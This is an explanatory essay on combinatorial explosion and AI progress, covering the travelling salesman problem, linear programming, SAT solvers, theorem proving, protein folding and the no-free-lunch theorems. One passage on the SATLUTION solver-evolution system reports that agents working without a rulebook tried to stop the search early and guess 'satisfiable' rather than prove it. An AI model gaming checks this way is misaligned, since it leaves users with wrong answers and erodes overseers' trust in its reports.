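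The minimum is usually not a tour. It may consist of several separate loops, or use half of a road. The program then adds a condition that every tour satisfies and this solution violates. If a group of cities forms a separate loop, the new condition is that the roads leaving the group must add up to at least 2. Solving again gives a higher minimum, and the process repeats. When it finds no more useful conditions, the program splits the problem into two cases, one that includes a particular road and one that excludes it. It discards any case whose lower bound exceeds the length of the best tour found so far. George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson solved a 49-city problem this way in 1954.

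A different kind of program finds good tours by starting with some tour and repeatedly exchanging a few roads for shorter ones. It gives no guarantee, but comparing its tour with the lower bound shows how much distance a better tour could save at most. Nobody knows the shortest tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, but researchers used this comparison to show that it would be at most about 3,600 kilometres shorter than their tour of about 7.5 million kilometres.

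In 2025 Cook and colleagues found a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that no shorter one exists. They have also proved that a tour of more than two million stars is within 0.001 percent of the minimum length.

These figures describe instances that people found interesting, but instances designed to be difficult can be much harder with far fewer cities. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong constructed instances with around 200 cities on which Concorde, the program used for the 85,900-city result, took up to a million times longer than on standard instances of similar size.

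### Linear programming

The lower bounds for tours come from linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under limits on other weighted sums. A bakery might use it to decide how much of each product to make from limited flour and oven time. The limits enclose a region with flat sides, called a polytope, and the best value always occurs at one of its corners. A polytope can have far more corners than limits. If each of 50 quantities lies between 0 and 1, there are 100 limits but 2^50 corners, about 10^15.

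The simplex method, which Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from one corner to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described distorted cubes on which Dantzig's rule for choosing the next corner makes the method visit every corner. Such cubes do not come up in practice, where the number of moves is usually a small multiple of the number of constraints.

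The simplex method takes exponential time in the worst case, but linear programming does not require exponential time. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time. That method is so slow in practice, however, that users stayed with the simplex method. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis as saying that for every polynomial-time algorithm there is an exponential one he would rather run.

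Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 to try to explain this. The analyst adds random noise of size σ to every number in an input and averages the running time over the noise. The smoothed running time for a given input size is the largest such average over all inputs. With no noise it equals the worst case, and with overwhelming noise it approaches an average case. Spielman and Teng proved that the smoothed running time of a version of the simplex method is polynomial in the number of variables, the number of constraints and 1/σ. Almost any small disturbance therefore turns a bad input for that method into an easy one.

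The theorem has weaknesses as an account of real software. The first bound contained the 86th power of the number of limits, though later proofs have reduced it enormously. Random shifts also destroy structure. Most entries in a real linear program are exactly zero, because most products use none of most materials, and the shifts would replace those zeros with small numbers. In a 2026 talk abstract, *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, the mathematician Sophie Huiberts still described the method as much faster than theory can explain. She also announced running-time guarantees based on assumptions that she and her colleagues took from the user manuals of commercial software.

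In November 2026 OpenAI published proofs that settled two old questions about linear programming. One grew out of Warren Hirsch's 1957 question of whether any corner of a polytope can be reached from any other in at most n − d moves along the edges, where n is the number of flat sides and d the number of dimensions. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a counterexample, a polytope that needs about 1.05(n − d) moves (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). This left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that the number of moves needed is always at most some polynomial in n and d. A public collaboration of mathematicians that Gil Kalai led in 2010 failed to prove or refute it (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*).

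OpenAI proved the conjecture false by showing that in some polytopes the distance grows faster than any polynomial. So no version of the simplex method that walks along edges from one exact corner to the next can run in polynomial time, however well it chooses its moves. This result is much stronger than Klee and Minty's, which concerned a single rule.

Huiberts expects the lower bound to have little effect in practice. The smallest polytope in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. More importantly, commercial programs depart from the textbook method by shifting the limits slightly as they go, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time. The lower bound applies to a simplified model of the software that omits these shifts.

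The other question was whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning one whose number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Khachiyan's ellipsoid method doesn't qualify, because it performs more operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits. OpenAI found an algorithm that does. It is deterministic and answers the ninth question on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of open problems, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026). The history of the ellipsoid method suggests that the new algorithm may not make any program faster.

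Kalai lists a third advance, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best strategy in a class of two-player games that involve chance but let both players see the full state of play. Researchers had looked for such an algorithm for decades, and nobody had proved that the games were hard.

### Better algorithms or faster computers?

Lighthill wrote that the combinatorial explosion rapidly cancels any gain in computer power. Fichte and colleagues tested a similar claim on satisfiability. They ran old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019, using 200 formulas from competitions held between 2009 and 2012. On both computers, each solver had 15 minutes per formula and 512 megabytes of memory. The table gives the number of formulas solved.

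| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| satz (1998), which does not learn clauses | 7 | 9 |
| Three clause-learning solvers of 1996–2003 (average) | 53 | 80 |
| Three clause-learning solvers of 2016–2019 (average) | 94 | 191 |

Twenty years of hardware improvements barely helped the solver satz, much as Lighthill would have predicted. They let the early clause-learning solvers solve 27 more formulas. New solvers on the old machine added 41, so algorithms contributed somewhat more than hardware. New solvers on new hardware added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains, because a faster computer helps more when the program wastes less of its work.

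Fichte and colleagues are cautious about how far this generalises. They chose formulas that old programs had some chance of solving, and developers had tuned modern solvers for modern machines. MapleSat, the 2019 winner, solved 195 formulas on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where an older rival solved more. The number of formulas solved is also a poor measure of speed. If a formula counts as solved when any program in a team solves it, the old programs on the new machine and the new programs on the old machine tie at 124.

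The split between hardware and algorithmic gains is more uneven in linear programming. The mathematician Martin Grötschel calculated the speedup for a single production-planning model, which would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003. Of this 43-million-fold improvement, he attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

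### Solvers that AI writes

People invented clause learning and its refinements over several decades. Since 2025 language models have been taking over part of this work. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) describes SATLUTION, an NVIDIA system in which AI agents rewrite entire solvers. The agents started with five programs from the 2024 competition. In each cycle one agent planned a change, another edited the code, and a cluster of 800 machines tested the result on that competition's 400 formulas in about an hour. After 70 cycles the researchers tried the evolved solvers on the formulas of the 2025 competition, which the agents had never seen. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344, against 334 for that year's winner and 331 for the runner-up on the same machines.

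The gain is real but modest, and the agents needed close supervision. Every "satisfiable" answer had to come with an assignment, and every "unsatisfiable" one with a proof that an independent program could check. In trial runs without the researchers' rulebook, some agents tried to stop the search early and predict that a formula was satisfiable. Of 20 cycles run without the rulebook, 7 failed outright and 8 made the solver much worse.

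In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had an agent build a complete solver with no human-written code. The solver handles formulas whose basic statements are equations between expressions, and its speed was competitive on standard tests. However, the agent could not get it to produce full proofs for every unsatisfiable formula.

In September 2026 Green and colleagues built solvers specialized for particular kinds of formula. They divided two decades of competition formulas into 189 families, each with a common origin, and had an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a new solver for each family. The agent saw four-fifths of a family's formulas, and the researchers scored its solver on the rest. A solver took an hour and a half to write and cost $37 on average. Including the time needed to check answers, the specialized solvers ran about five times faster than earlier competition winners,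 and at least 100 times faster on 14% of the families. The team also assembled a general solver from more than a hundred of them. It won the SAT track of the 2026 competition, though another program won the main track.

Many specialist solvers do not use clause learning. They recover the structure lost when the original question was translated into a formula, and use a method suited to it. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and shows by counting that the board has too few rows, a kind of argument that cannot be expressed briefly in resolution.

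This partly answers Lighthill's complaint that people must put the knowledge in by hand. The agent worked out which trick suited each family, though it could draw on sixty years of published human research on solvers. The approach also needs an objective that a computer can measure and answers that it can check quickly. Satisfiability meets both conditions unusually well. Green and colleagues say operating systems do not, because there is no way to check that a specialised one is correct.

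## What happened to the tasks the 1973 report wrote off?

A satisfiability solver starts from a formula that states its problem exactly. Most of the tasks in the 1973 report have no such formula, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a scrawl an "a" or a chess position promising. Programs now do these tasks by learning from examples. Lighthill expected learning to run into the combinatorial explosion too, and we can test that expectation by looking at how his verdicts held up.

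### Speech, handwriting, translation, chess and robots

Lighthill thought programs could learn to recognise only tiny spoken vocabularies. Canary-Qwen-2.5B, a speech recogniser that NVIDIA released in July 2025, gets about 5.6 words in 100 wrong on a standard mix of English recordings that includes meetings and company earnings calls.

Learning to recognise speech avoided a combinatorial explosion because words share parts. English words are built from about 44 sounds, and a program that learns the sounds can recognise words missing from its training recordings. A program that instead stored every word in every voice would need 50 million recordings to cover 50,000 words and 1,000 speakers. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values that training tunes to fit examples, finds shared parts such as these sounds without anyone listing them.

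Lighthill considered reading handwriting completely out of reach for computers. In November 2025 the historian Mark Humphries tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on handwritten English documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, and it got fewer than 2% of the characters wrong. Many of its mistakes were in punctuation and capital letters.

Lighthill also doubted that translation programs would be versatile enough to be commercially valuable. Google reported in August 2025 that people were using its products to translate about a trillion words a month. Lighthill was right that a good translator must know a lot about the subject. Language models get that knowledge from the text they train on, so translation is still weaker in languages with little written text.

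Chess programs in 1972 played like experienced amateurs, and masters beat them easily. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, at the end of the 25 years covered by Lighthill's forecast. In 2025 the free program Stockfish was rated above 3,600 and the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, near 2,840. Computers and people are rated in separate pools, so the comparison is rough, but with a gap of that size Carlsen would score about one point in a hundred games.

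Lighthill's verdict on robots has lasted longer than the others. He saw negligible hope that they would approach human hand-eye coordination, and remarked that even the coordination of an octopus was proving formidably difficult. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, about one every 50 seconds, but that was a single repetitive job. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, which consists of 50 simulated household chores, the winning program scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished chores. Lighthill did not blame the combinatorial explosion for the difficulty with robots. Part of the trouble is a shortage of training examples, since robots have nothing like the billions of pages of text that language models learn from.

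### How a learned guess shrinks a search

If a proof takes ten steps and a program has 100 legal choices at each one, blind search may have to examine 100^10, or 10^20, sequences. At a billion sequences per second, that would take about 3,000 years.

A model trained on earlier proofs can rank the possible steps. If the program tries only the five best-ranked steps each time, there are 5^10 sequences, just under ten million. This is a ten-trillionfold reduction, and it comes from lowering b, the number of choices at each step, in b^d.

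A second model can cut the depth, d, by scoring an unfinished proof on how close it seems to the end, so the program doesn't have to follow every line to its conclusion. The program looks four steps ahead, examining 5^4 = 625 continuations, then takes the first step of the best one and repeats. Ten rounds examine at most 6,250 continuations. Together the two models reduce the search by a factor of 1.6 × 10^16.

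The number of continuations still grows exponentially with the number of steps the program looks ahead. Looking eight steps ahead instead of four would mean 390,625 continuations per round. The program can also miss the proof if the right step is not among the top five or if the scores are inaccurate.

Lighthill knew about both devices. He wrote that a program searching for a path needs "a human estimate of the nearness of each node" to the goal. The estimates now come from a different source.

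Go is the best example of this because its search is so large. With about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, it has roughly 10^360 possible lines of play. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, learned to rank moves from 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and to score positions by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started from random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. In its training games, it searched only 1,600 continuations for each move.

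People gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, a learning method and a network design, but no guidance on good play. Similarly, the chess engine Stockfish has scored positions with only a neural network, and no hand-written formula, since February 2024.

Gwern Branwen points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that when Nathan Myhrvold appealed to provably hard problems to argue that intractability limits AI, he named chess and Go in the same passage as AI's most impressive successes. Both games are hard in the same sense when played on boards of unlimited size.

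### Theorem proving

Lighthill cited theorem proving as a task that the combinatorial explosion had made unworkable. Success there came late, and until 2026 programs had settled few questions that mathematicians cared about.

The systems that changed this pair a language model with a proof checker, usually Lean. Lean is a programming language in which mathematical statements and their proofs are written as code. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and results already proved. The model writes a proof, Lean reports where the proof fails, and the model tries again.

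This loop deals with a second explosion, the compounding of errors. Suppose a model gets each step right nine times in ten. It will produce a correct 100-step proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If it splits the proof into ten lemmas of ten steps and Lean checks each one separately, it needs about three attempts per lemma, or 29 short attempts in all. Without the checker, nobody would know which lemmas to keep. The model still has to use what it has learned about mathematics to think of lemmas that are both true and useful.

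Lean also provides a signal to train on. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by trial and error, and each proof that Lean accepted reinforced the choices that led to it. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

In research mathematics, the bottleneck was translating long arguments into Lean. According to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, a May 2026 paper from Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks but was full of errors. In July, Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told Fortune that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof. Buzzard's reason, according to Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, is that language models fill gaps in an argument with plausible padding.

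Buzzard was commenting on a different kind of success. An AI model had just refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 conjecture about when a system of polynomial equations can be run backwards. The model's single counterexample sends three different points to the same point. Like a solution to a satisfiability problem, a counterexample is hard to find and easy to check. A model's padding therefore does no harm in such cases, but long proofs remained an open question.

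In early September, Anthropic used a group of agents to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The agents took 11 days and wrote about 13 million lines. By 9 November, Anthropic's researchers could do the same in 30 hours, Quanta Magazine reports. While translating the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, the start-up Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

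New proofs came just as quickly. On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smoothly flowing fluid can develop infinite speed in a finite time. Its proof shows that this can happen when a smooth force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a system of about 10,000 agents that exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote some 130 billion tokens (fragments of text). The agents found the proof after 88 hours, and another model translated it into Lean in 17 more. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

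The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI's staff passed useful ideas from one group of agents to another. The general strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a singularity by combining an infinite series of well-behaved flows. Their forcing term was not smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions, and the AI supplied the missing step.

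Most results took much less computing. In October OpenAI published a large batch of new theorems, which took ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service, an average of about three hours each, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Torres's newsletter article *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. About a third came with formal proofs.

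Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic had set Claude on the problem in the summer, when it failed but found a related result. Borretti (2026), in *Re*, quotes Alpöge's account of the proof at length. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he steered the work to a real setting that resembled it. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

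The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks that volunteers finished within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

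Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that the shorter version passed the same kind of checks. The first proof was therefore far longer than necessary, as one would expect from a search that stops at the first answer that works. Understanding the proof is slower. The second draft of Rubinstein's guide for mathematicians ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that are proved only in the Lean code.

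These successes don't make theorem proving easy in general, and Stephen Cook's worst-case result of 1971 still stands. Failures are also less likely to be published. OpenAI announced in the summer that it had solved ten long-stalled problems for under $2,000 each, but the software developer Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. In September its agents tried every open Millennium Prize problem, and OpenAI then moved them to Navier–Stokes because it looked the most promising. But the critics of the 1970s said that programs would not prove interesting theorems, and that claim would still be wrong if every failure were published.

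Lighthill did correctly predict that programs for mathematics would advance through "detailed observation of how mathematicians actually prove theorems". He presumably meant that researchers would watch mathematicians and write down the rules, but language models learn directly from the mathematical literature.

### Protein folding, a modern parallel

Later sceptics made a similar forecast about proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain cannot find its shape by trying every possible one. If each of 100 links can take three positions, there are 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. A chain that tried ten trillion a second would need more than 10^27 years to try them all, yet real proteins often fold in less than a second.

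Computer scientists later proved that simplified versions of the protein-folding problem are NP-hard. The best-known version treats a protein as a string of water-repelling and water-attracting beads on a cubic grid. The best fold puts as many water-repelling beads as possible next to each other. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding this fold is NP-hard.

The technology writer Ramez Naam cited protein folding in his case against a rapid take-off in machine intelligence. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his claim that "even some important scenarios of protein folding are exponentially difficult". He thought improving intelligence would probably be as hard.

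In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those catalogued. When the database expanded in 2022, the institute rated about 35% of the predictions highly accurate and another 45% good enough for many uses.

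AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape directly instead of searching through possible shapes. It was trained on about 170,000 shapes that experimenters had measured over half a century. For a new protein, it first gathers similar chains from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change on one side of a contact often needs a matching change on the other. The network uses these clues to propose a shape, then refines it a few times.

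This is compatible with the hardness proof, which concerns exact answers in the worst case. Evolution has kept only proteins that fold fast enough to be useful to a cell. This speed was always a reason to think that a computer might find their shapes easily too. AlphaFold gives a good estimate of the shape, with no guarantee that it has found the best one.

So AlphaFold leaves the general problem unsolved. It reveals little about how a chain folds into its final shape. Some proteins have no fixed shape for it to predict. Others switch between two, and when Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold 2 on 98 of these in 2022, 94% of its predictions matched one of the known shapes and missed the other. AlphaFold is also less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, because it has fewer evolutionary clues to use. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, extended the method to proteins bound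 to DNA and to drugs, but biologists still have to run experiments to learn what an arbitrary new chain will do under arbitrary conditions.

### Computing power or knowledge?

One explanation for this progress is that computers became fast enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1970s that AI researchers were trying to do on small computers what brains do with far more computing power. He later estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. The computers in AI laboratories in the 1970s ran about a million a second.

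Computer vision in the 1970s was held back mostly by slow computers. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network from 2015, needs about four billion multiplications to label one photograph. A 1970s machine would have needed over an hour to do them. Training the network takes more than 10^18 operations, which would have taken the same machine some 44,000 years. The work grows only in proportion to the number of pictures, so it is not a combinatorial explosion. Lighthill himself complained of the computer time that robots needed to tell simple objects apart.

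Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the broader claim in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept building their own knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision, he wrote, and simpler methods with more computing power kept overtaking those programs. The choice of method still matters in Sutton's account, though people sometimes read him as saying that power is all that matters. He named two methods that make good use of power, search and learning, and more power affects them very differently.

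Lighthill's arithmetic is correct for blind search, where a trillionfold speed-up lets a chess program look only eight moves further ahead. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second when it won, but its builders had also given it a selective search and a scoring formula full of chess knowledge. When DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2018, it examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It needed only a thousandth of the search because it had learned to judge positions better. This shifted the computing effort from playing to training, where 5,000 specialised processors generated the practice games.

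Computing power and knowledge therefore multiply each other, so there is no general answer to which contributed more. Satisfiability solvers also gained about twice as much from new programs and new computers together as from the two separately. Mathematics is similar. Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026 but did so in November with Alpöge's guidance, although computers had not become vastly faster in between. But no earlier decade could have generated the 130 billion tokens that went into Navier–Stokes.

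AlphaFold is a partial exception to Sutton's lesson. Its designers built in facts about geometry, such as the rule that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined, and a method biologists had worked out for using evolutionary records. AlphaFold 3 dropped some of the built-in geometry and still did well, so the exception may be temporary.

### Which of the critics' claims survived

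The claim that people must put knowledge in by hand is false. AlphaGo Zero refutes it for games, where a program can produce its own experience. The case is less clear for mathematics and language, because the models learned nearly everything from human writing, and a defender of Lighthill could say that the intelligence is still human. But nobody sorted that writing into rules for each kind of problem, as he said heuristics required, and human mathematicians also learn most of what they know from other people's work.

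Lighthill's claim that learning runs into a combinatorial explosion was wrong for the tasks he applied it to. Vocabulary, handwriting and chess all have structure that a network can learn from a number of examples that people can collect or generate. Robots lag mainly where such examples are missing. His conclusion that no program could be both general and capable proved wrong along with these two claims, though only after the century he was forecasting had ended.

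What he and the other critics said about unguided search still holds. No program in this section succeeds by trying every possibility. If OpenAI had used the 130 billion tokens that went into Navier–Stokes to list possible proofs blindly, in an alphabet of 100 symbols, it would have listed every string of five symbols and a small fraction of those with six.

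## Does the no-free-lunch theorem rule out general problem-solving?

Lighthill concluded from experience that no program could be both general and capable. Two theorems from the 1990s seem to prove this mathematically. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all methods of learning from examples perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the same for search methods. Random guessing counts as a method, so no method does better than guessing on this average.

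The no-free-lunch theorems concern information, not computing time. Wolpert and Macready scored a search by how many different points it examines and ignored how long it takes, so a computer of unlimited speed would do no better. They also assumed that the search has no information about a problem except the values at the points it has already examined. The theorems therefore don't cover exact travelling salesman programs, which use the known distances between cities, or satisfiability solvers, which read the whole formula.

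### Eight functions and two searches

The smallest interesting example has three points, A, B and C, each with the value 0 or 1. A function assigns a value to each point, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. A searcher wants to find a 1 and may look at two points.

The first search always checks A and then B. The second checks C first, then A if the value at C is 0 or B if it is 1. The table shows the values each search finds on each function.

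| Values at A, B, C | First search sees | Second search sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both searches find a 1 on six of the eight functions. Only the second succeeds on 0, 0, 1, and only the first succeeds on 0, 1, 0. They also tie under any other way of scoring the values a search has seen, because each of the four possible sequences (0, 0; 0, 1; 1, 0; and 1, 1) appears twice in each column.

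The reason is that what a search has seen tells it nothing about what it has not. Suppose it has found a 1 at A. Four functions fit that observation. Two of them have a 1 at B and two have a 1 at C, so the next look is a coin toss wherever the search goes. The same holds after any observation, for any number of points and values. Wolpert and Macready's first theorem is the general statement. For any two search algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number m of points examined, and any list d of m values,

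Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over all functions f. A program that climbs towards high values therefore finds them no faster, on average, than one that deliberately heads for low values.

The theorem for learning works the same way. Suppose a learner sees the values at A and B and must predict the value at C. Two functions fit whatever it has seen, one with a 0 at C and one with a 1, so every prediction rule is right half the time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the general formula, in which every learner gets a fraction (k − 1)/k of the unseen cases wrong when there are k possible labels. A program that sorts unseen images into ten digits would be wrong 90% of the time, no matter how many examples it had studied.

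### When the tie breaks

The search methods tie because the table includes all eight functions and counts each once. In 2001 Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed that when all the functions in a set count equally, search methods tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that if the set contains a function, it also contains every function that has the same values shuffled among the points.

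The three functions with a single 1 form such a set. Each of the two searches finds the 1 on two of them. Without the function whose 1 is at C, the first search succeeds on both remaining functions, while the second succeeds on only one.

Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted the sets that meet the condition. The eight functions form 255 non-empty sets, of which 15 are closed under permutation. With eight points instead of three, their formula gives 511 closed sets out of about 10^77, or one in 2 × 10^74. The theorem would therefore almost certainly not apply to a set of problems picked at random.

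But nobody picks problems that way. Igel and Toussaint argue that the rare closed sets are unlikely to be the ones that matter in practice, because practical problems usually have some notion of nearness. Suppose a function gives the altitude of each square on a map, and no two neighbouring squares differ by as much as the highest peak and the lowest valley do. Shuffling the squares can put the peak beside the valley, which breaks the rule. The set of maps that obey the rule is therefore not closed under permutation, so some search method must do better than another on it.

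This doesn't show which search performs better or by how much. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) goes further and proves that local search, which looks near good points it has already found, beats blind search under certain conditions on how values vary between neighbouring points.

The tie can hold even when some functions are more probable than others. A later paper by Igel and Toussaint, *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, showed that it holds for any distribution in which functions that are shuffled versions of one another are equally probable. In the example, 1, 1, 1 could be a thousand times as probable as 0, 0, 0, and the two searches would still tie. One search can have an advantage only if some arrangements of the same values are more probable than others.

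### Simple functions and real data

One way for the world to do so is for simple arrangements to be more likely than complex ones. The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A very short program can produce a string of a million 1s, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Of all strings of 1,000 bits, at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

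An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of someone who has seen a blue sky every day for 1,000 years. If every sequence of colours were equally likely, the sky would be just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real data look like this noise by using a trained neural network to compress the labels of a data set. If the network gives a label the probability p, a standard code can store that label in about −log₂ p bits. For example, the labels for 50,000 pictures in ten categories take about 166,000 bits to store directly. If a network gives the right label a probability of 0.9 every time, they take about 7,600 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the network.

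Goldblum and colleagues greatly compressed the labels of two standard image datasets and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, even after counting everything needed to recover the labels, including the network and the decoding program. Random labels would almost certainly not compress this much.

They also found that networks favour simple answers even on tasks very different from those they were designed for. In one experiment, they took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained an image-recognition network on these images. The images had no spatial pattern for the network to use, but it still made good predictions for new rows.

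In another experiment they generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that the language model GPT-3 assigned to them. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula got longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings produced simple repeating patterns far more often than chance would.

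*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) tests neural networks on yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. Averaged over all of them, a neural network is right half the time on cases it has not seen, as Wolpert's theorem requires. But the network is biased toward simpler functions, and it does better than chance on those.

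Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the probability of a problem falls with its complexity, some learner beats guessing. They call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny. Their second, stronger result concerns a learner that always picks the simplest rule that fits its labelled examples. When those examples are a small random sample, the share of the remaining cases it gets wrong is at most roughly twice the complexity of the true rule, in bits, divided by the number of examples. If the rule takes 5,000 bits to describe, a million examples are enough to bring the error down to about 1%.

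The training sample has to be random. Suppose the cases are the 16 binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 and the label is the first digit. A learner trained on only the first eight cases sees only the label 0, guesses 0 for the other eight, and gets them all wrong. The learner in the theorem is also idealized, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Real networks can at best approximate that learner.

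The compression results come from data sets that people have collected, and people seldom keep a data set that nobody can learn to predict, so the sample probably overstates how common structure is. We also have to assume that future problems will resemble these data sets. David Hume pointed out in the 18th century that past experience can't justify this kind of assumption without circular reasoning, but every human forecast depends on it too.

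### Locality, symmetry and composition

Real problems tend to have simple structure, and in 2017 the physicists Henry Lin and Max Tegmark and the mathematician David Rolnick traced much of that simplicity to the laws of physics. Objects mostly interact with what is near them (locality), the same laws hold everywhere (symmetry), and large things form in stages from small ones (composition).

These regularities greatly reduce the number of values needed to specify a rule. Suppose a rule gives a score to every black-and-white image with a million pixels. An arbitrary rule needs a table with 2^1,000,000 entries, one for each image. If the score is a sum of contributions from single pixels and pairs of pixels, about 500 billion numbers specify it. If only neighbouring pixels interact, about 5 million are enough. If the rule is also the same in every part of the image, it needs only six: one for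 each of the four directions in which two pixels can be neighbours, one for a single pixel and one constant. Useful rules for real images are far more complicated, but image-recognition networks are also built on the assumptions that nearby pixels interact and that the same rule applies across the image.

Composition saves even more when a rule has many inputs. A complete table for a rule with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, has 10^20 entries. If the rule works by combining two values at a time, each time producing one of ten results, 19 tables of 100 entries are enough, or 1,900 entries in all.

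In 2025 David Danhofer, Tomaso Poggio and colleagues argued that this property, which they call compositional sparsity, explains the success of deep networks. They showed that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time has it, because such a calculation consists of a manageable number of steps that each handle only a few bits. Almost any task that a person or a machine can perform efficiently is therefore made up of small parts.

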